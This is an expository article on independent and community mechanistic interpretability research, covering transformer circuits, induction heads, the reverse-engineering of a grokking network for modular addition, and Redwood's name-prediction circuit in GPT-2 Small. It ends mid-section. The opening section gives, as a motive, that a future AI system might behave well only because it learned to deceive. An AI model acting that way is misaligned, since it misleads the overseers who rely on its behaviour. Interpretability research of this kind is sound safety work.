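# Independent and community research in mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2024

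## Mechanistic interpretability at the start of 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and activations to recover the algorithm the network runs. Training automatically adjusts the weights, which are numbers, until the network does its task well. The weights then stay fixed, and the network uses them to compute its activations, the numbers it produces for a given input. Nobody writes the algorithm by hand, and the trained network works without anyone knowing how. The researcher Neel Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability on the podcast AXRP to turning a compiled program back into source code.

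Mechanistic interpretability aims for more than other branches of interpretability do. It starts from a network's single components and the connections between them, and tries to find the causes of the network's behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes it from methods that only compare inputs with outputs, that score how much each piece of the input contributed to an answer, or that look for high-level concepts in a network's internal activity. Much of the motivation is safety. A future system might behave well because training gave it the intended aims or because it had learned to deceive, and its behavior alone may not reveal which. Nanda gave this reason on AXRP and said that the work being fun also carried quite a lot of weight for him.

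### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most of the work concerns transformers, the network design behind language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for example, "Eiffel" might become "E", "iff" and "el". A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

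Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. What a head adds at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j (the shares sum to one), and W is a matrix that fixes what the head copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that a researcher can study A and W separately, because where a head attends and what it copies from there depend on different weights. The layer's other part, the MLP, processes each position on its own. It consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream.

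After the last layer, a matrix U (the unembedding) turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. In a model that has learned the fact, "Paris" gets the highest score. Drawing on experiments by David Bau and Kevin Meng, Nanda guessed that early heads gather the pieces of the name at the token "Tower". MLP neurons would then respond to the combination by adding a direction that stands for "is in Paris", and later heads would carry this direction to the final "of".

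Since the stream is a sum, the logits are too. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

logits = U (embedding + head outputs + MLP outputs)

and a researcher can multiply a single head's output by U to read off how far that head pushed "Paris" above "Rome". Nanda called this direct logit attribution.

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers small enough to describe completely with algebra. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so at best it stores which token tends to follow which, as "Barack" is followed by "Obama". One layer of attention adds patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in mind". The weights also explain an odd class of errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its weights cannot represent all three words jointly. The models had at most two layers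 and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had had much less success with MLPs and called this a major weakness.

### Circuits and how to test them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, and that the weights connecting them form circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behavior. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one circuit detects cars by combining window detectors in the upper part of an image patch with wheel detectors in the lower part. In transformers, the parts are more often whole attention heads and MLPs.

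The car circuit also shows why single neurons make poor units of study. One layer after the clean car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Their hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and the network loses little as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition makes the weights harder to interpret, however. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible links. Bereska and Gavves list other possible explanations for neurons with mixed meanings, namely feature directions that don't line up with neurons and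 redundancy caused by noise in training. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, later became the popular tool for separating these directions.

Researchers who call part of a network a circuit are making a causal claim, which they test by intervening on the network. In ablation, they replace a part's contribution with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measure the effect. If the model stops answering "Paris" when they zero one head, that head mattered. But a head can matter even if ablating it has little effect. Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, later found heads in the language model GPT-2 Small that contributed heavily to an answer yet seemed dispensable under ablation, because a head in the next layer compensated for their loss.

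Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Nanda's example uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The researcher saves every activation from the first prompt, then runs the second, overwriting one activation at a time to see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Most overwrites have no effect. In the early layers, the answer changes when the overwrite is at the last token of "Colosseum". Over a band of middle layers, the effect shifts to the last token of the sentence, and after that, overwriting at the landmark's position no longer changes the answer. The experiment shows where the information is at each layer, but not what computation the model performs on it.

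Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write both kinds of intervention as one quantity, the indirect effect of a component z on some measure m of the output:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z₁ is the value the component normally takes on that input, and z₂ is the value the researcher replaces it with. Setting z₂ to zero is one form of ablation, and setting it to the component's value on another prompt is patching.

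A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun, without intervening in the network. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information correlated with the property. Mueller and colleagues note that probing studies often lacked consistent baselines and seldom checked whether the network used the information the probe found.

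Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behavior. If the full model scores "Paris" four logits above "Rome", and the proposed circuit scores it three logits above with everything else ablated, the circuit recovers three quarters of the behavior. The figure depends on what the researcher substitutes for the ablated parts, and in 2022 researchers had not agreed on how faithful a circuit had to be to count as found.

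### Induction heads

Later work relies on one circuit in particular, the induction head. In a text of the form "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position, so the residual stream at "sat" contains information about "cat". The second, the induction head, uses that information to attend from the second "cat" to "sat", and copies "sat" into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this because the second head needs the output of the first. The rule works for any A and B, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorized pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified such heads by showing models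 a random sequence of tokens twice. Patterns learned from ordinary text do not help predict random tokens, so a correct continuation has to come from the earlier copy.

Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th, in 34 transformers over the course of training, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning jumped in the same narrow window early in training. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the jump moved too. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models, they had only correlations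 to support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and some other change in the same window could explain those correlations.

### Where the work was done

Early mechanistic interpretability research centered on the Circuits thread in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Six OpenAI researchers wrote its opening essay, *Zoom In*, and the project aimed to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one. The thread was unusually open, in that it took short articles on a single circuit, ran in a public Slack channel and offered small projects to newcomers who asked, but its combined author list has only nine people. Distill stopped publishing in July 2021, citing burnout among its volunteer editors (Distill, 2021).

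By then Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, was at Anthropic, where the focus moved from images to language. Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework* in December 2021 and the induction-heads paper in March 2022, both in its Transformer Circuits Thread. *A Mathematical Framework* lists Anthropic as the affiliation of all 25 authors and says that nobody had yet attempted a comparable project for language models.

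University researchers had long worked on related questions. Mueller and colleagues trace the practice of extracting rules from a network's weights to 1986, and credit Vig and colleagues with popularizing causal scores for neurons and attention heads in 2020. But few people outside the two company teams worked on the narrower problem of recovering a language model's algorithm piece by piece from its weights.

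### What outsiders had, and what they lacked

Outsiders could take part because the models being studied were small. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Ablating each head in turn on a short prompt takes 144 runs, which finish in minutes on the free hardware of Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. A toy transformer needs little enough computing power to train from scratch. Public weights mattered as much as size, because a company that sells access to a model through an interface normally lets customers see the model's text but not its activations. Nanda said in the documentation of TransformerLens, the open-source library he wrote after leaving Anthropic, that many important open problems needed only a small model and a Colab notebook.

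It was unclear how far findings in small models applied to large ones. Nanda's best evidence that they did was the induction head, which his colleagues at Anthropic first found in two-layer toy models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion). Beyond that case, he called it an empirical question without much data. He saw one advantage in small models for people worried about AI risk, which was that publishing results about them seemed less likely to help companies build stronger systems than publishing fixes for the largest models.

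Tools were the most immediate gap. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) publicly described the tools Anthropic had built for itself, but did not give outsiders a working program. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda found that open-source software was useful for training or running models but offered very little for examining their internals. Anthropic did not release an open-source library for tracing circuits until 2025.

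Beginners also had no course and no public list of open problems sorted by difficulty. The Transformer Circuits Thread had some exercises and rough recorded talks. Nanda complained about how much he had had to work out for himself, and as late as 2024 Bereska and Gavves described the accessible introductions as scattered across blog posts and lists.

The lack of a standard of evidence was harder to fix. Olah and colleagues had written in 2020 that researchers did not agree on what to study or how to judge a result, and Mueller and colleagues found that evaluation was still mostly ad hoc four years later. Researchers often name a neuron after the texts that activate it most, but this can mislead. Nanda cited a study of the language model BERT in which a neuron seemed to represent dates and facts when tested on Wikipedia text, and song lyrics when tested on other text. In a laboratory, a skeptical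 colleague might catch such a mistake before publication. Someone working alone had to find it without that help, and Nanda counted the ability to look for flaws in one's own results among the most important skills in the field.

Laboratories paid their researchers to work on mechanistic interpretability. A student might be able to do it as part of a degree, but anyone else needed a grant, savings or free time.

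### Who counts as independent

"Independent" and "community" research here means work by people outside the large AI companies: students, research grant recipients, hobbyists, and the staff of small nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The definition depends on where people worked when they did the research, regardless of their earlier or later jobs.

Nanda is the clearest borderline case under that rule. He worked under Olah at Anthropic, left to do independent research, and joined DeepMind's interpretability team at about the time his AXRP interview came out. While independent, he studied grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. He also built TransformerLens in that period, modeling its core features on Garcon. Both count as independent work, but they are weak evidence of how far a newcomer could go alone, because he already had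 training that a self-taught student in 2022 could not get.

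## Reverse-engineering a network that learned modular addition

Nanda started his grokking project as a holiday distraction a few months after leaving Anthropic. In early 2022, OpenAI researchers had reported grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen data, in small networks trained on arithmetic. Tom Lieberum, another independent researcher, had reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer and noticed that its activations were periodic, and Nanda worked out the algorithm that produced this pattern.

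He posted the result on 15 August 2022 and announced it in his blog post *Interlude* as the first interesting results of his independent work. He then turned it into a paper for ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference, with Lieberum, Jess Smith (also independent), and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley.

### The task and the network

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to read three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and produce the answer at the last one. They trained it on about 3,830 pairs, 30% of the 12,769 possible (113 × 113), and tested it on the rest.

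The network had a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set. The optimizer was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a very high weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping on the training examples.

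Training minimizes the loss, a measure of error that is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of about 4.7. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed high. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

### Addition as rotation

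The network had learned to turn each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. As a runs from 0 to 112, the angle goes around the circle k times in equal steps. The main network in the paper used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and his coauthors called its key frequencies.

First, the embedding maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b. This is easy for a network because the embedding has a separate row for each number and can store any function of a.

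Next, the network has to add the two angles. Adding the coordinates does not do this, but multiplying them in the right combinations does:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Products are harder to compute because a transformer mostly adds and rescales. Two of the four attention heads compute some of the products. A head multiplies the content it copies by an attention weight, and in these two heads both are waves of the same frequency. The other two heads only amplify the embedded waves. The MLP neurons compute the remaining products through their activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves produces, among other terms, some of their product.

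Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step is only a weighted sum. The logit for c adds up the results over the key frequencies:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

where the αₖ are positive weights. No separate step subtracts 113, because an extra full turn leaves a cosine unchanged.

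If a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer is c = 37, so a + b − c is 113. Then w × 113 = 2πk, which is k full turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. At k = 14, with angles in units of 1/113 of a turn, the number 100 has an angle of 14 × 100 = 1,400 units, or 12 full turns and 44 units. The number 50 has an angle of 700 units, or 6 turns and 22 units. Without the full turns, the two angles add up to 66 units. The answer 37 has an angle of 518 units, or 4 turns and 66 units, which is the same position on the circle.

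A single frequency would separate right from wrong answers only narrowly. For c = 45, a + b − c is 105, and at k = 14 the cosine is 0.998. The other frequencies settle it:

| Frequency k | Cosine for c = 37 | Cosine for c = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Sum, with equal weights | 5 | 1.395 |

Nobody designed this procedure or steered the network toward it. Nanda had not thought of it before he found it in the weights, though he mentions a friend who came up with it independently while exploring grokking. Other researchers had earlier plotted the embeddings of networks trained on this task and seen the numbers fall on a circle. The procedure explains this result, because plotting cos(wa) against sin(wa) gives a circle.

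### Evidence for the algorithm

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary table of 113 entries needs all 56 possible frequencies. The network's embedding had noticeable weight on only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. Attention patterns, neurons and logits all repeated at the same few frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

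Nanda and colleagues then looked for the identities themselves. The combined matrix that carries the neurons' activations to the logits had almost all its weight in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Reading the MLP along the cosine direction for k = 14 gave

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

plus small terms. The identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they very nearly are. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, across all 113 logits for all 12,769 pairs.

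A good fit doesn't show that the network relies on these waves, so the researchers tested this with ablations. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was noise rather than an overlooked part of the algorithm. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, while deleting just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.

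Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed from run to run. The team also varied the number of layers, the share of pairs used for training and the modulus. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the rotation algorithm. The fit was poorer when the team replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. At the lowest dropout rate, the cosines accounted for less than three quarters of the variance in the logits.

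Some details stayed unexplained even in the main network. Nanda did not know why the embedding kept a sixth frequency that the neurons barely used. His original, longer run also had a second small jump at about epoch 43,000, after which the "=" token began attending to itself.

### What happened during training

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they defined two measures of how much of it was present at each epoch, using saved copies of the network.

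Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It shows how well the rotation algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the reverse. The researchers delete the key frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs. A memorized table of answers spreads over all frequencies, so deleting a few hardly damages it, whereas a network that relies on rotation loses its answers. The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

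| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Total size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training falls, test stays high | Stays high | Falls | Rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls sharply |

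During circuit formation, accuracy stayed flat for 8,000 epochs. But excluded loss was rising, so the network was relying more and more on rotation, even for pairs it had already memorized. Accuracy jumped suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the network's output on unseen pairs. The steady progress during circuit formation is evidence against an earlier explanation that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the data until it finds one that generalizes.

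Weight decay seems to drive the process. Memorizing takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while the rotation algorithm takes the same amount. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalized straight away. Without weight decay or another form of regularization (any pressure toward simpler solutions), it did not grok. The team speculated that the switch is abrupt because each part of a circuit is of little use until the others exist, so progress starts slowly and then accelerates as more parts form.

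The safety motive behind the paper was to understand abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, but the two measures describe a jump only after the fact, because the researchers chose the frequencies by looking at the finished network. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they could not predict when a jump would come. Their analysis also took a great deal of manual work, and the measures apply to only one arithmetic task.

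### From clocks to permutations

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third and a way to undo each combination. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group, in which the order of combination matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the rotation algorithm was a special case of an algorithm that works for any finite group. Bilal Chughtai led the work under Nanda's supervision while in MATS, a mentorship program for AI safety research. The idea came from a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, and Marks supplied the first version of the general algorithm.

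The proposal uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

logit(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when c is the correct answer ab. For clock arithmetic, ρ(a) is a 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by the angle wa. The trace is then 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is Nanda's formula, and each key frequency is a separate representation.

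Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups. In their main network, trained on permutations of five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged. The number and choice of representations a network learned varied with its random starting weights. They concluded that networks learn circuits from a common family, but which ones a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary, so a researcher who has reverse-engineered one network can't assume that the next one uses the same circuits.

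### A dispute over the same network

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated Chughtai's setup for permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. Dashiell Stander worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. He and his coauthors found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and that these values sorted the permutations into cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. They concluded that the network checks which blocks the answer belongs to, without multiplying matrices.

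The simplest case involves parity. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it, and odd otherwise. Combining two permutations gives an even one if their parities match and an odd one if they differ. One neuron in Stander's network receives +1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the right permutation. The inputs cancel when the parities match. If the left is even and the right is odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron fires, which indicates an odd answer. If the left is odd and the right is even, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with opposite signs to detect that case.

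Other neurons test whether the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular position, such as object 5 in position 1. The right permutation acts first and moves object 5 to some position m. Object 5 ends up in position 1 only if the left permutation then moves whatever is at m to position 1. The neuron receives one of the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the right permutation, depending on m, and one of the same numbers from the left permutation, depending on which position it sends to position 1. Training has set these values so that they cancel exactly when the two positions match. Five objects have 25 such tests, one per pair of object and position, and the results together identify a single permutation.

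Both teams tested their explanations experimentally as well as fitting a formula. In Chughtai's network, deleting the directions for the main representation of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while Stander and colleagues ran causal experiments on each property of their circuit. Chughtai's account had a weakness in its own figures, where the matrix product ρ(ab), on which the algorithm depends, accounted for only 11% of the variance in the main group of neurons, and the team set aside another 12% as a side effect. Even so, the paper had gone through peer review and included ablations, and its network had only one hidden layer and did textbook mathematics. Stander's team needed extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations differed, and concluded that confidence is very hard to justify even in such a simple setting.

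### Later work on modular arithmetic

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for plain modular addition from Nanda's algorithm, which they called the Clock. Nanda's finding therefore describes one solution that training can reach, and his team had not tried a wide enough range of variations to find the other.

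*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) set out to find a single description of the circuits because earlier work had found different ones in different settings. According to its survey of that work, networks consisting only of an MLP had used every available frequency, while transformers had used far fewer. The survey also mentions a proof that the Fourier solution maximizes the margin, roughly the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. This proof gives a theoretical reason why training would produce waves.

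The method took longer to work on multiplication modulo a prime. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposed two new Fourier measures of progress and found that one tracked grokking well for addition and the other for multiplication. Networks trained to multiply seemed to use all frequencies at once, which looked like a different and messier algorithm.

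*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the mess to the choice of Fourier transform. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a Fourier transform suited to multiplication, the embedding needed only a few frequencies again and the neurons formed clean groups. The network was converting multiplication into addition and then using the clock algorithm.

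Other extensions changed the task or the kind of network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained networks to add as many as five numbers, and found that grokking weakened as the number of inputs grew. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating model to do modular addition on pictures of numbers. In the simplest version of the task, where each number always had the same picture, the model also learned periodic features and combined them using the trigonometric identities.

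### What peer review added

Nanda's forum post and the conference paper describe the same algorithm but emphasize different things. The post's main claim was that grokking appears whenever networks are trained with limited data and regularization on a task they learn in a sudden jump. Nanda supported this with experiments, such as a network that grokked five-digit addition from only 700 examples, and marked the parts he considered speculative. The paper moved those experiments and speculations to the appendices and focused on the two loss measures, a framing that Steinhardt suggested. It also added systematic checks across random starts, sizes and moduli, mostly done by Chan and Smith, whereas the post had examined one network closely and others only in passing.

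In a later review of his own project, Nanda said that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better. He credited most of this to Chan, who also did almost all the work of meeting academic conventions, which Nanda found tedious. The conference gave the paper a spotlight, a distinction for selected submissions, and Nanda thought acceptance made the work look more legitimate and made it easier to cite. But he thought peer review probably accounted for less than half of the paper's effect on the growth of the field. A Twitter thread with around 300,000 views had done more to make people aware of it.

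Readers also reviewed the post in its comments. One argued that the sudden jumps were an artifact of the AdamW optimizer, then withdrew the argument in January 2023 after finding a mistaken assumption in it and running a small experiment.

### Newcomers

In the post, Nanda listed follow-up questions, offered to advise people who took them up, and said he was looking to hire a research assistant. He suggested that a complete beginner train a transformer on modular subtraction and repeat his analysis, and he published his code as a Colab notebook. The work was funded by a regranting scheme backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but repeating it cost almost nothing. In his review, he reported that at least one of the people he mentored through MATS had entered the field because of this project. He also counted more than 100 citations in under a year, though he discounted many of them because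 they came from papers that needed a standard reference for the field.

He attributed the appeal to a partly accidental choice of problem. Machine-learning researchers already wanted an explanation of grokking, whether or not they cared about interpretability, and the network that showed it was unusually easy to reverse-engineer.

Balcells (2024) describes following the path in *Grokking Modular Addition*. Dani Balcells and Régis Schiavi were at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, where a group had just worked through most of ARENA, a course in the technical skills of AI safety research. The pair chose the grokking paper as an optional project and found it harder than the rest of the course.

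For Balcells, the most interesting step, and a hard one, was learning to view the data differently. Running all 12,769 inputs gives each neuron a list of 12,769 activations with no obvious pattern. Arranging them in a 113 × 113 grid, with a along one side and b along the other, reveals a clearly repeating pattern. He also had to get used to reading the embedding matrix by column, following one dimension across all 113 numbers, instead of looking at one number at a time as he would have expected. The notebook borrows heavily from the ARENA material and loads a saved training run rather than training a new network, so it adds little independent confirmation of the result. It does show that by 2024 people outside any research institution could follow the whole analysis using a free course and TransformerLens.

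### Why Nanda thinks the result overrated

Nanda remained proud of the paper and valued it mainly as a proof of concept that a researcher could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network in detail. But he thought people made too much of its particular findings. His techniques depended heavily on the mathematics of modular addition and were of little use on real models. Grokking is also fragile, since it needs an amount of data within a narrow range and a very large number of passes over the same examples, whereas large language models rarely see the same text twice. He therefore considered it misleading to treat grokking as a key to how language models learn.

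He also warned that newcomers underestimated the jump in difficulty from this network to even a one-layer language model. He thought research on networks trained for small algorithmic tasks was largely exhausted, and he had turned to language models in his own work and the projects he supervised.

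## Redwood Research's name-prediction circuit and causal scrubbing

In November 2022, three months after Nanda posted his grokking results, a team at Redwood Research published a circuit from GPT-2 Small, a model that had not been trained for the purpose of studying it. The circuit predicts a name in ordinary English sentences. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

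Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The coauthors included Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the grokking paper, and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, an overview of circuit research, lists the first author, Kevin Wang, as a freshman at Harvard.

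The team built its prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with single-token words, drawn from 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name (such as "Mary") minus its score for the wrong one (such as "John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

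### Path patching

The researchers worked backward from the output, using a technique they introduced in the paper. Ordinary activation patching overwrites a head's output and lets the change spread through everything that comes after, so it doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching isolates the route from one chosen head to one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
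2. Run the original prompt again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other attention head at its saved value from the original, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the value that now arrives at the receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the input to a later head.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value and letting everything after it recompute.
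5. Measure how far the logit difference falls, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The three-name prompt has the same grammar but no right answer, so patching removes only the information about who is who.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, a few heads in the last layers had notable effects on the logit difference. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised it, while 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. (The layer number comes first, and both numbers count from zero.) The team then investigated what controlled the three heads that raised the logit difference.

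An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at its own position and a key from each position it could attend to, and it attends more to positions whose keys closely match the query. The value is the content it copies from those positions. Using the queries of the three helpful heads as the receiver, the team found four more heads, then repeated the process until they reached the earliest layers.

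### The 26 heads

The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. (The abstract that ICLR lists for *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28.)

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
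| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

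In the example sentence, the duplicate token heads write a signal into the residual stream at the second "John", marking that the name has occurred before. The induction heads add the same signal using the output of the previous token heads. An induction head would normally raise the probability of whatever followed "John" last time, but here its output mainly marks the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads move the signal to the end of the sentence and write it into the name movers' queries. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the signal reduces their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary".

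To check the copying separately, the team took the residual stream at a name, applied a name mover's weights to it as if the head attended only there, and looked at which tokens the result favored. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers had the same property with the sign reversed. Wang and his coauthors speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss.

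What the S-inhibition heads write was less obvious. They could pass on the name "John", or they could pass on the position of the first "John". To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John but its first occurrence has moved to where Mary was. Patching from this prompt into the original gives the name movers the right name and the wrong position, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Getting the name wrong but the position right only lowered it to 1.77. With both wrong it was −3.16. A simple sum fits all the combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

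logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is wrong, and t is 1 for the right name, −1 for the wrong name and 0 for an unrelated name. So the heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence. This position seems to be relative, because lengthening the opening without changing the distance between the two Johns had no effect.

The account covers only attention heads. The model could still do the task after the team removed any single MLP except the first, but not after they removed all the later MLPs together. The team did not study what these later MLPs contribute. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

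### Heads that compensate for missing ones

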